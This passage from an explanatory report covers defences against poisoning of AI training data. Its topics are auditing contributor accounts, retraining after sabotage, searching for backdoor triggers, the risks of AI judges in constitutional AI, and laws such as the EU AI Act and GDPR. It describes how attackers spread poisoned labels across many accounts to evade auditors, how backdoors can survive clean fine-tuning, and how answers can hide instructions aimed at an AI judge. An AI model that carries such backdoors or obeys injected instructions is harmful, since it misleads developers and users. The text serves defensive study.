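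Auditors can recognize an attack more easily when they can see all of an account's conversations together. A strange word in one conversation looks like a typing error, but it looks deliberate if it also appears in half of the account's other 399 conversations. An attacker who spreads the same examples across 200 accounts removes this clue, unless the auditor also searches for phrases shared between accounts. Auditors can make better use of their time by sampling more heavily from the busiest contributors and from rare subjects, where a few false labels matter most.

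### Removing bad data and testing the model

Deleting a saboteur's examples from the dataset does not change a model already trained on them. The safest repair is to retrain the reward model without those examples, then retrain the chatbot from a version that predates the bad data. Further training on clean data takes less computation but may suppress a backdoor without removing it, as Sanderson and colleagues found. If the dataset is public, other developers may hold copies that nobody can withdraw.

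Before starting a full repair, a developer can train two reward models, one with a suspicious group's data and one without, and compare their scores on response pairs that staff have labelled. This tests whether the group's data changed anything important, and the developer doesn't have to prove what the group's members intended. The test prompts should include phrases that are common in the group's prompts, because the two models may differ only where those phrases appear.

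Testing the finished chatbot is useful for finding needless refusals, favouritism and open weaknesses, but a secret trigger is hard to find by trial and error. Trying each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary with ten harmful requests would take 320,000 answers, which is feasible. But there are more than a billion ordered pairs of tokens, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens. A developer with good records can shorten the search by testing phrases that appear in only a few contributors' work, though a model that passes could still have a backdoor.

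### Relying less on the contributor pool

In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, published in 2022, a language model picks which of two answers better follows a set of written principles, and its choices replace crowd workers' labels about harm. Workers would therefore have no harm labels to sell, and a group of friends could not outvote other workers on them. Developers can also produce far more labels with a model than they could afford to buy from people.

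The judge then becomes the most valuable target. A saboteur with one account in 100 can falsify about 1% of the labels, but a judge with a backdoor could mislabel every pair that contains the trigger. Asking the same judge three times does not produce three independent labels. If the developer trained the judge on preference data from a crowd, earlier sabotage could affect every label it produces. An answer may also contain text that instructs the judge to prefer it, much as attackers hide instructions in emails that AI agents read.

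Outsiders may still supply the prompts and sometimes the principles. In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped draft by proposing and voting on them online. Fake accounts and coalitions could manipulate an open version of such a vote, as they could a preference dataset, and a single successful proposal could affect millions of labels. But principles are short and public, so a strange one is much easier to notice than a strange label.

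Rewards in mathematics and programming can be checked automatically, so they do not depend on human opinion, although outsiders who write the tasks can still plant triggers. This method does not work for much of the safety data, because no simple program can decide whether advice about a drug is helpful or dangerous.

A mixed system would use AI judges for most labels and human raters for a random sample. If their disagreements were concentrated on one subject, the developer would have reason to examine both the judges and the raters. A small human sample is also easier to protect, because the developer has fewer people to verify, pay and get to know.

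### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the origin of training data. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. Most must also keep technical documentation on where the data came from, how they selected it and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some hiring and credit-scoring tools, must document how they collect and label data and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning.

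None of these rules limits one person's share of a dataset, requires each account to belong to a different person or prescribes how many labels a developer should check. The public summary describes broad categories of data, so a provider could fill it in accurately without revealing that 20 accounts had written most of its red-team prompts. California's training-data transparency law, in force since January 2026, likewise requires developers of generative AI to provide a high-level description of their datasets.

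ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, includes a control under which an organisation documents how it records the provenance of its data. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily and can choose how detailed those records are.

Privacy law limits the records a company can keep for audits. A log that links every label to a contributor is personal data under the GDPR, even if it uses codes instead of names, as long as someone can connect the two. The company must have a legal basis for keeping the log, collect no more data than it needs, delete the data when that need ends and generally give contributors a copy of their own data on request. Audits are still possible, but a developer has to decide before collection begins what data an investigator would need and for how long.
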